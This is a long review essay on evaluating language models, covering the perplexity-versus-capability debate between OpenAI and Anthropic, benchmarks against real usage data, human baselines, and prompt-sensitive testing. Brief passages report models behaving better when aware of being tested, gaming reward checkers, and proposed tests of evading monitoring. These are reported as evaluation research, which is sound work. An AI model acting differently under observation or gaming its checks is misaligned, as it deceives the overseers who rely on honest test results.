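Part of perplexity's appeal is that OpenAI can use it for years, whereas models soon reach the top of most benchmarks. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the proposal, gives log-perplexity on a set of OpenAI's own source code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. An apparently small improvement in prediction therefore accompanied a very large change in what the models could do, although OpenAI also changed its other training methods over the same period.

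Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurements, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its test set of code is small.

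Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

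The table gives some of the figures from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and from a more detailed report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's.

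| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores differ by 22 points, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability. A limit on prediction performance set between those two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Over longer periods the two measures move together, as they have across the Claude models, but not at a steady rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models had been falling roughly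 four to ten times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the number. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look bad at prediction, and it could change details of pretraining to make that happen. This would do little harm to the finished product, because customers do not pay for low loss. Making the model look bad at the tasks customers do pay for would hurt the company much more.

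Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, four recent Claude models scored between 2.67 and 3.19, and those with stronger pretraining did better. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because the best-scoring model, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

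Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The disagreement is therefore more about whether perplexity is a good enough warning sign than about what it measures. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that perplexity cannot reliably rank models that have had different kinds of later training. They are weaker evidence about everyday usefulness, because the capability index is made up of benchmark scores. For limits on AI, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score measured after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

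## How do benchmark tasks compare with what people ask language models to do?

People use language mostly to talk to one another. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, call conversation the "core ecological niche for language". They filmed families and friends chatting, often while eating or playing games, in 12 languages from five continents. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they counted 2,053 times someone interrupted to sort out a problem in hearing or understanding, about one every 1.4 minutes.

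Listeners did this in three main ways. They could say "Huh?" and leave the speaker to work out what went wrong, ask "Who?" to pick out the unclear part, or ask "She had a boy?" to offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. The third is probably the closest thing in ordinary talk to an entailment item, because the listener states a hypothesis about what the speaker's words meant and wants a yes or no. Unlike in an entailment item, though, the listener has to come up with the hypothesis, and the speaker, who knows what they meant, judges it.

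None of the four tests lets a system ask a question back. At most, as in SQuAD 2.0, it can decline to answer. People ask for clarification every minute or two in conversation, but on these tests a system that guesses well will outscore one that would have asked a sensible question.

### What people ask for

Records of what people ask language models now cover millions of conversations, though AI companies hold most of them. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a program to sort a sample of messages by topic without any researcher reading them. The sample contained 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The Claude figures below come from the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, in which Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what they produced. The figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer office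 tasks.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2024 to July 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Unit | Messages | Conversations |
| Most common uses | Practical guidance 28%, writing 28%, seeking information 21% | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
| Programming | About 4% | About a sixth |
| Use outside work | About 73% by July 2025 | Personal use about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends; coursework counted separately |
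| Left out | Business plans, under-18s, people not logged in | Claude Code (the programming tool) and other companies' software built on Claude |

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also divides the messages by purpose. About 49% ask for information or advice, 40% ask the model to produce something, and 11% do neither, such as when someone is reflecting or playing. So about half of the messages look something like question answering, but most differ from the questions in SQuAD, where the answer is a span of text in a supplied paragraph. Someone who asks what to cook for a guest who can't eat eggs wants suggestions, and no span of text is the right answer. The 21% of messages that seek information are closer to SQuAD, but those users seldom have a paragraph that contains the answer.

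Writing requests are less like the four tests. About two thirds of them ask ChatGPT to change text the user supplied, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Word analogies and next-word prediction are not among the common requests, although a language model produces every reply by predicting one token after another.

The two columns are hard to compare because Anthropic's figures count conversations, while the ChatGPT figures count messages. A chat or Cowork conversation with Claude that produces a blog post typically takes 13 rounds but counts once in Anthropic's figures. A similar exchange with ChatGPT would add 13 messages to the total for writing.

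The measured share of each use also depends on how conversations are categorized. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the previous edition of Anthropic's index that coding was the top use of Claude's chat service in February 2026, at 35%. Its share dropped to a sixth in the June edition, but this doesn't show that people stopped asking about code, because that edition sorts conversations by their main output. A conversation in which Claude explains a bug may now count as an explanation.

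What people ask for also changes with the date and time of day. Anthropic found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and that tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. A benchmark could match real use only for a particular product, group of people and period.

Outside researchers can study public logs, such as WildChat, whose collectors gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Unlike company reports, these logs let researchers choose their own questions and read the messages. But public datasets lean towards casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). That seems likely, since few people would paste a confidential contract into a chat they had agreed to publish.

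### Uses without a benchmark

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared common uses of language models with the benchmarks that AI companies report. They first derived six kinds of use from a study of Danish workers, using job tasks that ChatGPT was expected to speed up greatly. Next, they took the 100 most common work tasks from a set of four million prompts to Claude and assigned each task to one or more of the six kinds. Those 100 tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts. Finally, they looked for a suitable benchmark for each kind among about twenty that companies had cited when releasing models, and searched more widely where they found none.

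| Kind of use | Share of use | Best benchmark found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena: people choose between two models' web pages |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generation (drafting, ideas) | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena, creative writing: people choose between two models' pieces |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | SimpleQA: short factual questions |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | MRCR: finding passages planted in a long text |
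| Data structuring (such as reformatting references) | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many tasks belong to several kinds. The overlap makes the gap for reviewing look larger than it is. Miller and Tang count fixing software errors as both technical assistance and reviewing, and SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks they examined, tests whether systems can repair faults in real programs. ContractNLI, the entailment collection built from non-disclosure agreements, also covers one kind of reviewing. The gap is clearest for reviewing everyday writing, such as checking whether an email has the right tone, where there is no single correct answer to score against.

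Summarisation is less well covered than the table suggests. Summarising a text mostly involves deciding what matters in it, and a system can find a planted passage without doing that for the rest of the text. Miller and Tang reported models' scores on a different benchmark, FACTS Grounding, which checks whether answers stay faithful to a source document.

They also found that hardly any of the benchmarks measured how much time or effort a model saves its user. This omission is serious for office tasks, because a draft that takes an hour to correct may be worse than no draft.

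The two researchers assigned the tasks by their own judgement, and the prompts overrepresent programmers. They cite a survey in which 88% of employees who used AI had non-technical jobs, and suggest that programmers send more prompts each. Counting people rather than prompts would probably give more weight to writing and summarising, for which they found few benchmarks.

### Looking up facts and asking for advice

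A benchmark on the right subject can still contain the wrong kinds of question. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares 6,070 questions that people asked language models about the climate with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a graduate-level benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. About half of the people's questions came from WildChat and a similar public log, and the rest came from members of the French public using a specialised climate chatbot.

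A language model labelled each question by topic, by what the asker wanted and by the form of answer expected. It gave up to three labels of each type, ranked by relevance, and higher-ranked labels counted for more. When there were three, their weights were 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The researchers then compared each label's share in the two sets.

The largest difference was in topic. Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of the real questions. People often asked about climate policy and the switch to cleaner energy, which the benchmark barely covered. Looking up a fact accounted for as much as 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 points more than in real use, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. Most of the benchmark required a name, a number, a brief statement or a choice between options, while people mostly wanted paragraphs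 or lists.

These differences in purpose and form remained when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions on atmospheric science. They did this because the topics could have caused the differences, since questions about atmospheric physics may invite short factual answers.

The result concerns a single family of benchmarks. ClimaQA is meant to test scientific knowledge, and a graduate exam in climate science need not resemble the questions the public asks. The mismatch becomes a problem when someone uses the scores to choose a model to answer the public.

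### What users say after the first reply

People often work out what they want only after seeing a reply that falls short. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, used this observation to build a benchmark from 4.8 million conversations based on WildChat. For example, someone might ask for a birthday message for a colleague, read the result and write, "Shorter, and don't mention her age." The follow-up reveals two expectations, that the message should be short and should leave out her age. Li and colleagues extracted 34,876 such expectations from 12,000 conversations, or about three per conversation.

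They then gave the opening requests to six models and had GPT-4o rate, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully), how well each reply met the expectations. On a sample of 283 expectations, its ratings agreed closely with those of four people. GPT-4o was itself one of the six models and scored highest, but it averaged only 2.72, while the others scored between 2.00 and 2.69. The replies did relatively well on coherence and consistency, and worst on practicality, versatility and following the user's constraints. The researchers also asked models to predict from the opening request what the user would want, and ten guesses from the best model covered only about 40% of the expectations.

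The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues used as criteria only things that the first reply in the original conversation had failed to provide. This leaves out whatever that reply got right, as well as conversations in which the user was satisfied and left. A score of 2.72 therefore doesn't mean that users are generally dissatisfied. The scores are also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other five models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

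Some of the expectations were probably impossible to guess. Nothing in the request for a birthday message shows that the colleague is sensitive about her age, and the user may not have thought of it before reading the draft. A friend helping with the message might have asked how long it should be, but the benchmark scores a single reply, so a model that asked would presumably get a low mark for not writing the message.

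### How realistic are benchmark tasks in general?

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Among other things, they recorded how closely each benchmark's tasks resembled real ones, and they could place a benchmark in several categories.

| Kind of task | Example | Share of benchmarks |
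|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world task | Turning a request in plain English into a database query | Under 10% |
| Partly real task | Shopping requests from real people, carried out on a mock website | 32.3% |
| Representative task | Exam-style science questions | 36.9% |
| Constructed task | Questions about what characters in an invented conversation believe | 40.7% (28.5% used only such tasks) |

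The lack of complete real-world tasks supports the critics' claim that benchmarks rarely reproduce what people do. But a constructed task can test something more common than a real one does. Few people ever need a database query, whereas many have to work out what someone else in a conversation believes, which the constructed example tests. The categories also leave room for judgement. When two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the benchmarks, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, averaging 0.52 across all the questions on the review form.

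Benchmarks may favour short answers partly because they are easier to score. A program can instantly check a name or a multiple-choice letter, but a judge has to assess the paragraphs of advice that people asked for in the climate conversations. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, and 40% included multiple-choice questions. Only 13% used human ratings for any part of the score.

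In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) object to benchmarks that are too simple and tidy to reflect real situations. They had 240 people use a 100-point slider to rate the possible answers to 30 items from each of ten benchmarks, covering topics such as irony, dark humour, social situations and moral judgement. On average, only 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer, and fewer than half agreed on more than a quarter of the items. Many people were also unsure, since about 58% of the ratings fell between 20 and 80.

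The official answer to one item is that the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but most participants leaned toward "supportive". People often have to judge whether a remark is supportive, but rarely from a single sentence. In conversation, a listener would know what the speaker was replying to and might have heard a sharp tone.

The participants rated answers but did not rate how realistic the tasks were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many official answers are doubtful, while the complaint about realism is based on argument. More realistic items might not produce more agreement. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave readers whole paragraphs, the readers disagreed more.

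### When the mix changes the winner

A benchmark with sound items and correct answers can still rank the wrong model first if it has the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose that the test and users' requests both consist only of lookups and text rewrites. Model A gets 95% of lookups and 60% of rewrites right, and model B gets 88% and 75%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test: 80% lookup, 20% rewriting | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88.0 | 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 75 = 85.4 |
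| Use: 30% lookup, 70% rewriting | 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5 | 0.3 × 88 + 0.7 × 75 = 78.9 |

Model A scores 2.6 points higher than model B on the test, but B is 8.4 points better for the users. The ranking reverses even though the models are the same and every test item may be good.

A benchmark with the wrong mix of tasks can still rank models correctly. A scores 7 points higher than B on lookup and 15 points lower on rewriting, so the two tie when lookup makes up 15/22 of the items, or about 68%. The benchmark picks the wrong model only if that figure falls between its share of lookup and the users' share. With proportions like those in the climate comparison, 60% lookup in the benchmark and about 20% in use, B would lead by 1.8 points on the benchmark and 10.6 in use, so a buyer might wrongly think the choice hardly mattered. If one model were better at both tasks, it would lead with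 any mix.

Publishing a separate score for each kind of task would solve much of this problem, because users could then weight the scores to match their own use. They would still have no score for tasks the benchmark leaves out, such as reviewing emails. Weighting the scores also assumes that a model does as well on users' own lookups and rewrites as on the test's. Experiments such as ChatBench examine this assumption by having people work with a model on benchmark questions.

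### What usage records miss

Weights based on usage records give every request equal importance. A question about a drug interaction counts as much as a request for a limerick, although a wrong answer to the first could put someone in hospital. Frequency can also be a poor guide to value at work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' sessions with Claude, but that surveyed scientists considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

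The records also show only what people ask of today's tools. Someone who has had bad legal advice from a chatbot may stop asking it about the law, so the records no longer show that need. They also leave out people who don't use the tools. A benchmark that copied current use would therefore favour tasks that models already do well enough for people to keep requesting them. Use can also change quickly. According to UNU, information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use while writing fell from 36% to 24%.

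Questions that people ask other people are a useful check on what they ask language models, because the askers have no reason to avoid what machines do badly. The questions in VizWiz, for example, came from blind people asking human helpers. Liu and colleagues collected 1,023 questions from climate forums on Reddit and found them broadly similar in topic, purpose and expected form of answer to those people had asked language models, so people do not seem to have avoided asking the models many kinds of climate question.

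## Must a test be natural for the person or for the model?

Comparing benchmarks with the requests people make measures how natural a test is for people, but the same test may be more or less familiar to a model. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word, while the people who played Redwood Research's guessing game had hardly ever tried it. When people are unfamiliar with a task, the human baseline may be too low, which makes models look better by comparison. A model may also fail an unfamiliar task even though it has the ability the researcher wants to measure.

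### How researchers measured people

SuperGLUE is a 2019 collection of ten language-understanding tests, including RTE. By 2023 the best systems had outscored people on six of the ten, and on both versions of SQuAD. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from.

| Test | Source of the human score | Items people answered | Best system's lead, in points |
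|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Majority vote of five paid workers | 500 of 3,000 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | Majority vote of five paid workers | 100 of 3,245 | 3.4 |
| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | Majority vote of four native speakers | All 166 | 7.8 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | Average of individual scores | 300 of 1,400 | People ahead by 2.3 |
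| SQuAD 1.1 | One worker's answers, scored against other workers' | All | 8.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Majority vote, with about five answers per question | All | 4.1 |

"Human performance" therefore means the score of a group's majority vote on some tests and an individual's score on others. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. A system that scored 90% would score higher than each person but lower than their vote. In practice, people tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting usually helps less than this.

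The small samples also make the human scores imprecise. People scored 89.0% on their 100 BoolQ items, which gives a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 points. Their score on the full test could easily lie between 83% and 95%, a range that includes the best system's 92.4%.

People also had little practice. The RTE figure comes from *Human vs. Muppet*, in which Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. Their workers were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. Because inexperience lowers scores, Nangia and Bowman called the result a conservative estimate. They also trained BERT on small amounts of data, to put it in a position more like the workers', and concluded that learning such tasks from few examples was still hard for the models of the time. For six of its tests, *SuperGLUE* (2019) used workers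 who had practised and checked their answers against the official ones, and kept only those who did at least as well as the median worker, which raises the human baseline.

Some of the official answers are wrong, which lowers people's scores more than systems'. One MultiRC question asks what affects an object's motion. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. Nobody could get both right by understanding the passage, but a system trained on many items from the same source can learn patterns in the labels. Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 participants at a conference, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three of them. They had picked these items because they seemed doubtful, so the result doesn't give an error rate for the whole test.

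The GLUE items on which all five of Nangia and Bowman's workers agreed provide better evidence. People's advantage over the systems was, on average, more than 3 points larger on these items than on the full test. On some tasks the systems scored lower on these items than on the full test, which suggests that quirks of the data had helped them answer some of the other items correctly.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman understanding, but that they also could not show people were still better. That seems right about understanding, though the scores do show that the systems matched the official answers more often than lightly trained, modestly paid workers did. Newer models may well read better than most people, but a higher score on the same tests would not show this, because the comparison would still be with those workers.

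The choice of participants can matter as much as the method. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and models could tell if an ambiguous "they" meant one person or several. Native-speaking crowdworkers were right about 69% of the time, whether or not they had described themselves as experts in English. Local students who spoke English as a second language were right 80.8% of the time. A model that scored 75% would therefore do better than the crowdworkers but worse than the students.

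The problem also affects newer benchmarks. In the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and judged existing methods too loose and too poorly documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. Even a sound baseline may not give a simple ranking. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 models at tasks such as judging how similar two texts are. People came fourth overall, but their position varied a great deal with the task, the language and the quality of the data.

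Declerck and colleagues recommend better training and higher pay for the people whose scores serve as the human baseline. This would make the comparison fairer but less ecologically valid. A worker who had spent a week on entailment exercises would be more comparable to a system trained on thousands of them, but less representative of ordinary readers. The right baseline depends on whether the researcher's claim is about skill at the test or about understanding in general.

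### Food at the end of the maze

To find out whether a mouse can remember a route, an experimenter puts food at the end of a maze, so that the mouse gets what it wants by using its memory. The blogger nostalgebraist, writing as nost (2021), argued in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* that researchers should test language models in the same way, and called this "ecological evaluation". Here "ecological" means that the test fits what the system was trained to achieve. A test can therefore be ecological for a model even if people never perform the task in daily life.

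GPT-3 was trained only to predict how a text continues, and people who were ignorant, careless or joking wrote much of that text. If a prompt looks like a weak pupil's homework, the most probable continuation may well be a wrong answer. A model that produces it has predicted the text correctly, but a researcher will mark it as unable to do the sum. Bronfenbrenner's definition of ecological validity fits this case well, because the researcher supposes that the prompt is a request to solve a problem, while for the model, given its training, it is a document to continue.

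nostalgebraist drew two consequences. Prompting will usually underestimate what a model can do. It will also tend to exaggerate how much models improve with size, because a score combines *guessing which task the researcher means* with *doing the task*, and larger models are better at both. Suppose a small model attempts 50 out of 100 translations and a large one attempts 90, and each gets 80% of its attempts right. They score 40 and 72. The score has nearly doubled although the larger model translates no better than the smaller one.

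Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-3. The writer janus found that when the model failed to translate from French without solved examples, it often had not attempted a translation, and sometimes produced more French instead. The examples helped mainly by making clear that the researcher wanted a translation.

In the comments on *larger language models may disappoint you*, janus reported how well GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers. It sorted 28% correctly after a plain description of the task, 50% after ten solved examples, and 76% after a prompt written like documentation for the Python programming language, which contained no solved examples and no extra information about how to sort. Testing only the plain description would have badly underestimated the model. But nostalgebraist doubted that even 76% showed a general ability to sort. He suspected that the model was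 combining memories of many short programming tutorials, and took its dependence on the wording as a sign of this. A low score after one prompt can therefore mean that the ability is hidden or that it is fragile, and trying more prompts won't always show which.

His remedy was to give the model a direct signal of what the researcher wants, for example by training it on correct answers to the task or by building it into an agent that earns reward only if it understands some text. He thought the risk of teaching a new ability instead of revealing an existing one was unlikely to matter much, because adjusting only a small part of a model's parameters can work about as well as adjusting them all, and so small a change seems more likely to strengthen something the model already had.

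### The comparison with BERT

By this standard, the GPT-3 results were hard to interpret. On most tasks, nostalgebraist noted, GPT-3 with a few solved examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model roughly 500 times smaller that had been trained on each task. GPT-3's training, unlike BERT's, had not rewarded it for doing these tasks well. Either GPT-3 was far more able than its scores suggested, or making a model 500 times larger had gained very little. Prompting could not show which was true, and he wrote that no one knew.

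The comparison was slightly uneven because BERT was usually given more examples than GPT-3, though only a few hundred for some tasks. It still weakens the conclusion that GPT-3's 69% on RTE showed a difficulty with comparing sentences. The model may instead have had difficulty recognizing that the task was to compare them.

A commenter on the post objected that training might also fail to draw out an ability the model has. nostalgebraist agreed that training gives only a lower bound on ability, but said that every test does. A student who knows the mathematics may fail an exam after bad news from home, but one who doesn't know it will almost never pass by luck. In his view, training differs from other tests because it constantly adjusts the model to raise its score, so an ability that would raise the score is unlikely to stay unused.

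That reply works for failures, but it claims too much about successes. Training teaches a model whatever raises its score, which may not be the ability the researcher wants to measure. On SNLI, for instance, a classifier could learn the crowdworkers' writing habits instead of how to judge entailment. Similarly, a mouse that can smell the food may reach it without using its memory. Ecological evaluation in nostalgebraist's sense therefore needs test items without giveaways more than prompting does, because a prompted model has had less chance to learn the giveaways.

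He corrected himself when he published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it. "No one knows" had been wrong. A paper from that March had described P-tuning, in which training finds the best numbers to feed a model in place of a hand-written prompt. With it, GPT models did about as well on SuperGLUE as BERT models of similar size. This supported his claim that ordinary prompts had hidden much of what GPT models could do. It did not settle the question about GPT-3, because he knew of no such result for a model that large. (He also expected larger models to remain weak at abstract reasoning. That forecast has failed, but the argument about measurement does not depend on it.)

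### Tests that hide ability

Developmental psychologists have long had a similar problem with children, who may know the answer and still fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. They call these extra difficulties *task demands*. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether these demands affect weaker models more than stronger ones, as they affect younger children more than older ones. They used 13 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), all trained only to predict the next word.

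They measured each of four abilities in a more demanding and a less demanding way:

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Completing number patterns | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of set answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word is likely to come next | Read off the word's probability directly |
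| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one of the tempting items, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50. An answer of $3 seems right, but then the chair would cost $13 by itself.

Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the difference between the methods tended to be smaller for larger models. The trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting tempting answers, though the Pythia family of models mostly did not show it. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. Both abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding methods.

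Guessing may explain part of the result for number patterns, because a weak model that chooses from a fixed set of answers will sometimes be right by chance. It cannot explain the results for word prediction, where both methods use the probability of the same word, or for grammar, where both methods offer two sentences.

The word-prediction result bears most directly on ecological validity. "What word is most likely to come next?" is the obvious way to give a person the task, but it was the worse way to measure models that had been trained only to predict the next word. A researcher who used only the question would have overestimated how much better large models were at prediction, because part of the difference came from how well they handled the question. This fits nostalgebraist's worry about mixing two abilities in one score, although the largest model Hu and Frank tested is now small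 and old.

### Judging a model by the problem it was trained to solve

Although a model's training can hide its strengths, researchers can also use what they know about that training to decide where to look for weaknesses. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and must later find them, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. A biologist could have predicted this from how the two birds live. The paper applies the same reasoning to language models, whose main problem during training was predicting the next word of text from the internet. It calls this the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal.

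"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do better when the right answer was probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. One such task was decoding a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Rare versions of a task were also harder. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, which is common online. Given the same sentence in a 12-place cipher, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

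A benchmark built from everyday material would probably miss this weakness, because the obvious way to test decoding is to encode ordinary sentences, and few of those are unlikely. Asking the model would not have revealed it either. After GPT-4 had answered 15 questions of these kinds incorrectly, McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate how hard each had been from 1 to 10, and it rated them all 1.

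McCoy and colleagues also warn against starting from tests designed for people. There are often many ways to get a question wrong, and these tests are designed to catch the mistakes people make, so a model may seem more human than it is. They propose first finding out how a model behaves, using tests suggested by its training, and then asking how far people behave the same way. People also handle probable sentences more easily. McCoy and colleagues suspected that this effect would be weaker in people than in GPT-4, but they did not take the second step and test it.

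By then, models were trained on more than next-word prediction. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which had also been trained by reward to solve reasoning problems. It did much better than earlier models on the rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. The researchers concluded that a full account of a model has to include every kind of training it has had.

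### What are a machine's abilities for?

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) question whether researchers can yet design valid tests of machine abilities. They argue that psychologists have two advantages when they test people. First, psychologists can draw on many reasoning tasks that people really perform, and people who do well on one such test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. Second, psychologists have an account of what the abilities are for. Apes cooperate and compete with others of their kind, so it makes sense that they would keep track of what others know and want. Psychologists therefore expect different tests of this ability, known as theory of mind, to give consistent results in humans and other great apes, and the tests do.

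Language models have no such history of living in groups. Someone could reply that the models learned to simulate human minds by predicting what people write. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin answer that this assumes, without showing, that good prediction comes from simulating whatever produced the text. They argue that without an account of what counts as success for a model, a theory-of-mind score or an IQ does not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. They do not conclude that machines lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone has a way to measure it.

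Their argument is stronger against claims about general faculties than against claims about particular tasks. A calculator has no evolutionary history either, but anyone can test whether it adds correctly, because its users decide what counts as success. A law firm likewise needs no theory of what machine intelligence is for to test whether a model finds the exceptions in its contracts. But it would need such a theory, or other evidence, to infer from the result that the model understands language.

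Models have also changed since nostalgebraist described systems that only continued text. Developers now use rewards to train them to follow instructions and finish tasks, which arguably gives them the kind of setting that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin could not find. A request to check a summary against a report resembles the situations in which such a model was rewarded, much as a maze with food resembles the mouse's search for a meal. For these models, instructions that are natural for a person to give have become a natural way to test the model. janus had already noticed in 2021 that OpenAI's first instruction-following models usually tried to carry out one-line requests, while models without that training responded chaotically.

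It is less clear how far this training changes a model and how far it reveals what was already there. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on responses without the matching instructions, and the models still learned to follow instructions. They suggest that the link between instructions and responses was already present after ordinary next-word training. By contrast, Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared 17 models on 24 features of their language and argues that the goals of training shape these features more than a model's size does. That study concerns how models write, so it is only indirect evidence about what they can do. Together with o1's remaining trouble with improbable messages, it suggests that a model's setting is a mixture of everything it was trained for, including prediction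 as well as reward.

Reward is also a flawed account of what an ability is for, because developers can reward only what they can score. If a model earns reward whenever an automatic checker accepts its summary, training favours summaries the checker accepts, whether or not they are accurate. The model will then do well on a test that uses a similar checker, because the test matches its training, but researchers will learn little about whether a reader could rely on its summaries.

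Reward also does not provide the agreement between tests that psychologists rely on. To find out whether theory of mind tests agree for models as they do for people, researchers would have to give several of them to many models and compare the results.

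## What can an artificial test show that a natural one cannot?

Decoding a 12-place cipher exposed a weakness in GPT-4 that ordinary sentences would have hidden, even though hardly anyone needs to perform that task. Psychologists had developed a general defence of such tests decades earlier, when critics complained that laboratory experiments were too unlike everyday life.

### Experiments that need not resemble life

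Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that critics of artificial experiments often mistake their purpose. The experimenter may want to find out whether something can happen at all, or whether subjects behave under specially arranged conditions as a theory implies they should, rather than to predict what happens outside the laboratory. An artificial setting can even strengthen a conclusion, because an effect that appears in conditions that ought to prevent it must be powerful.

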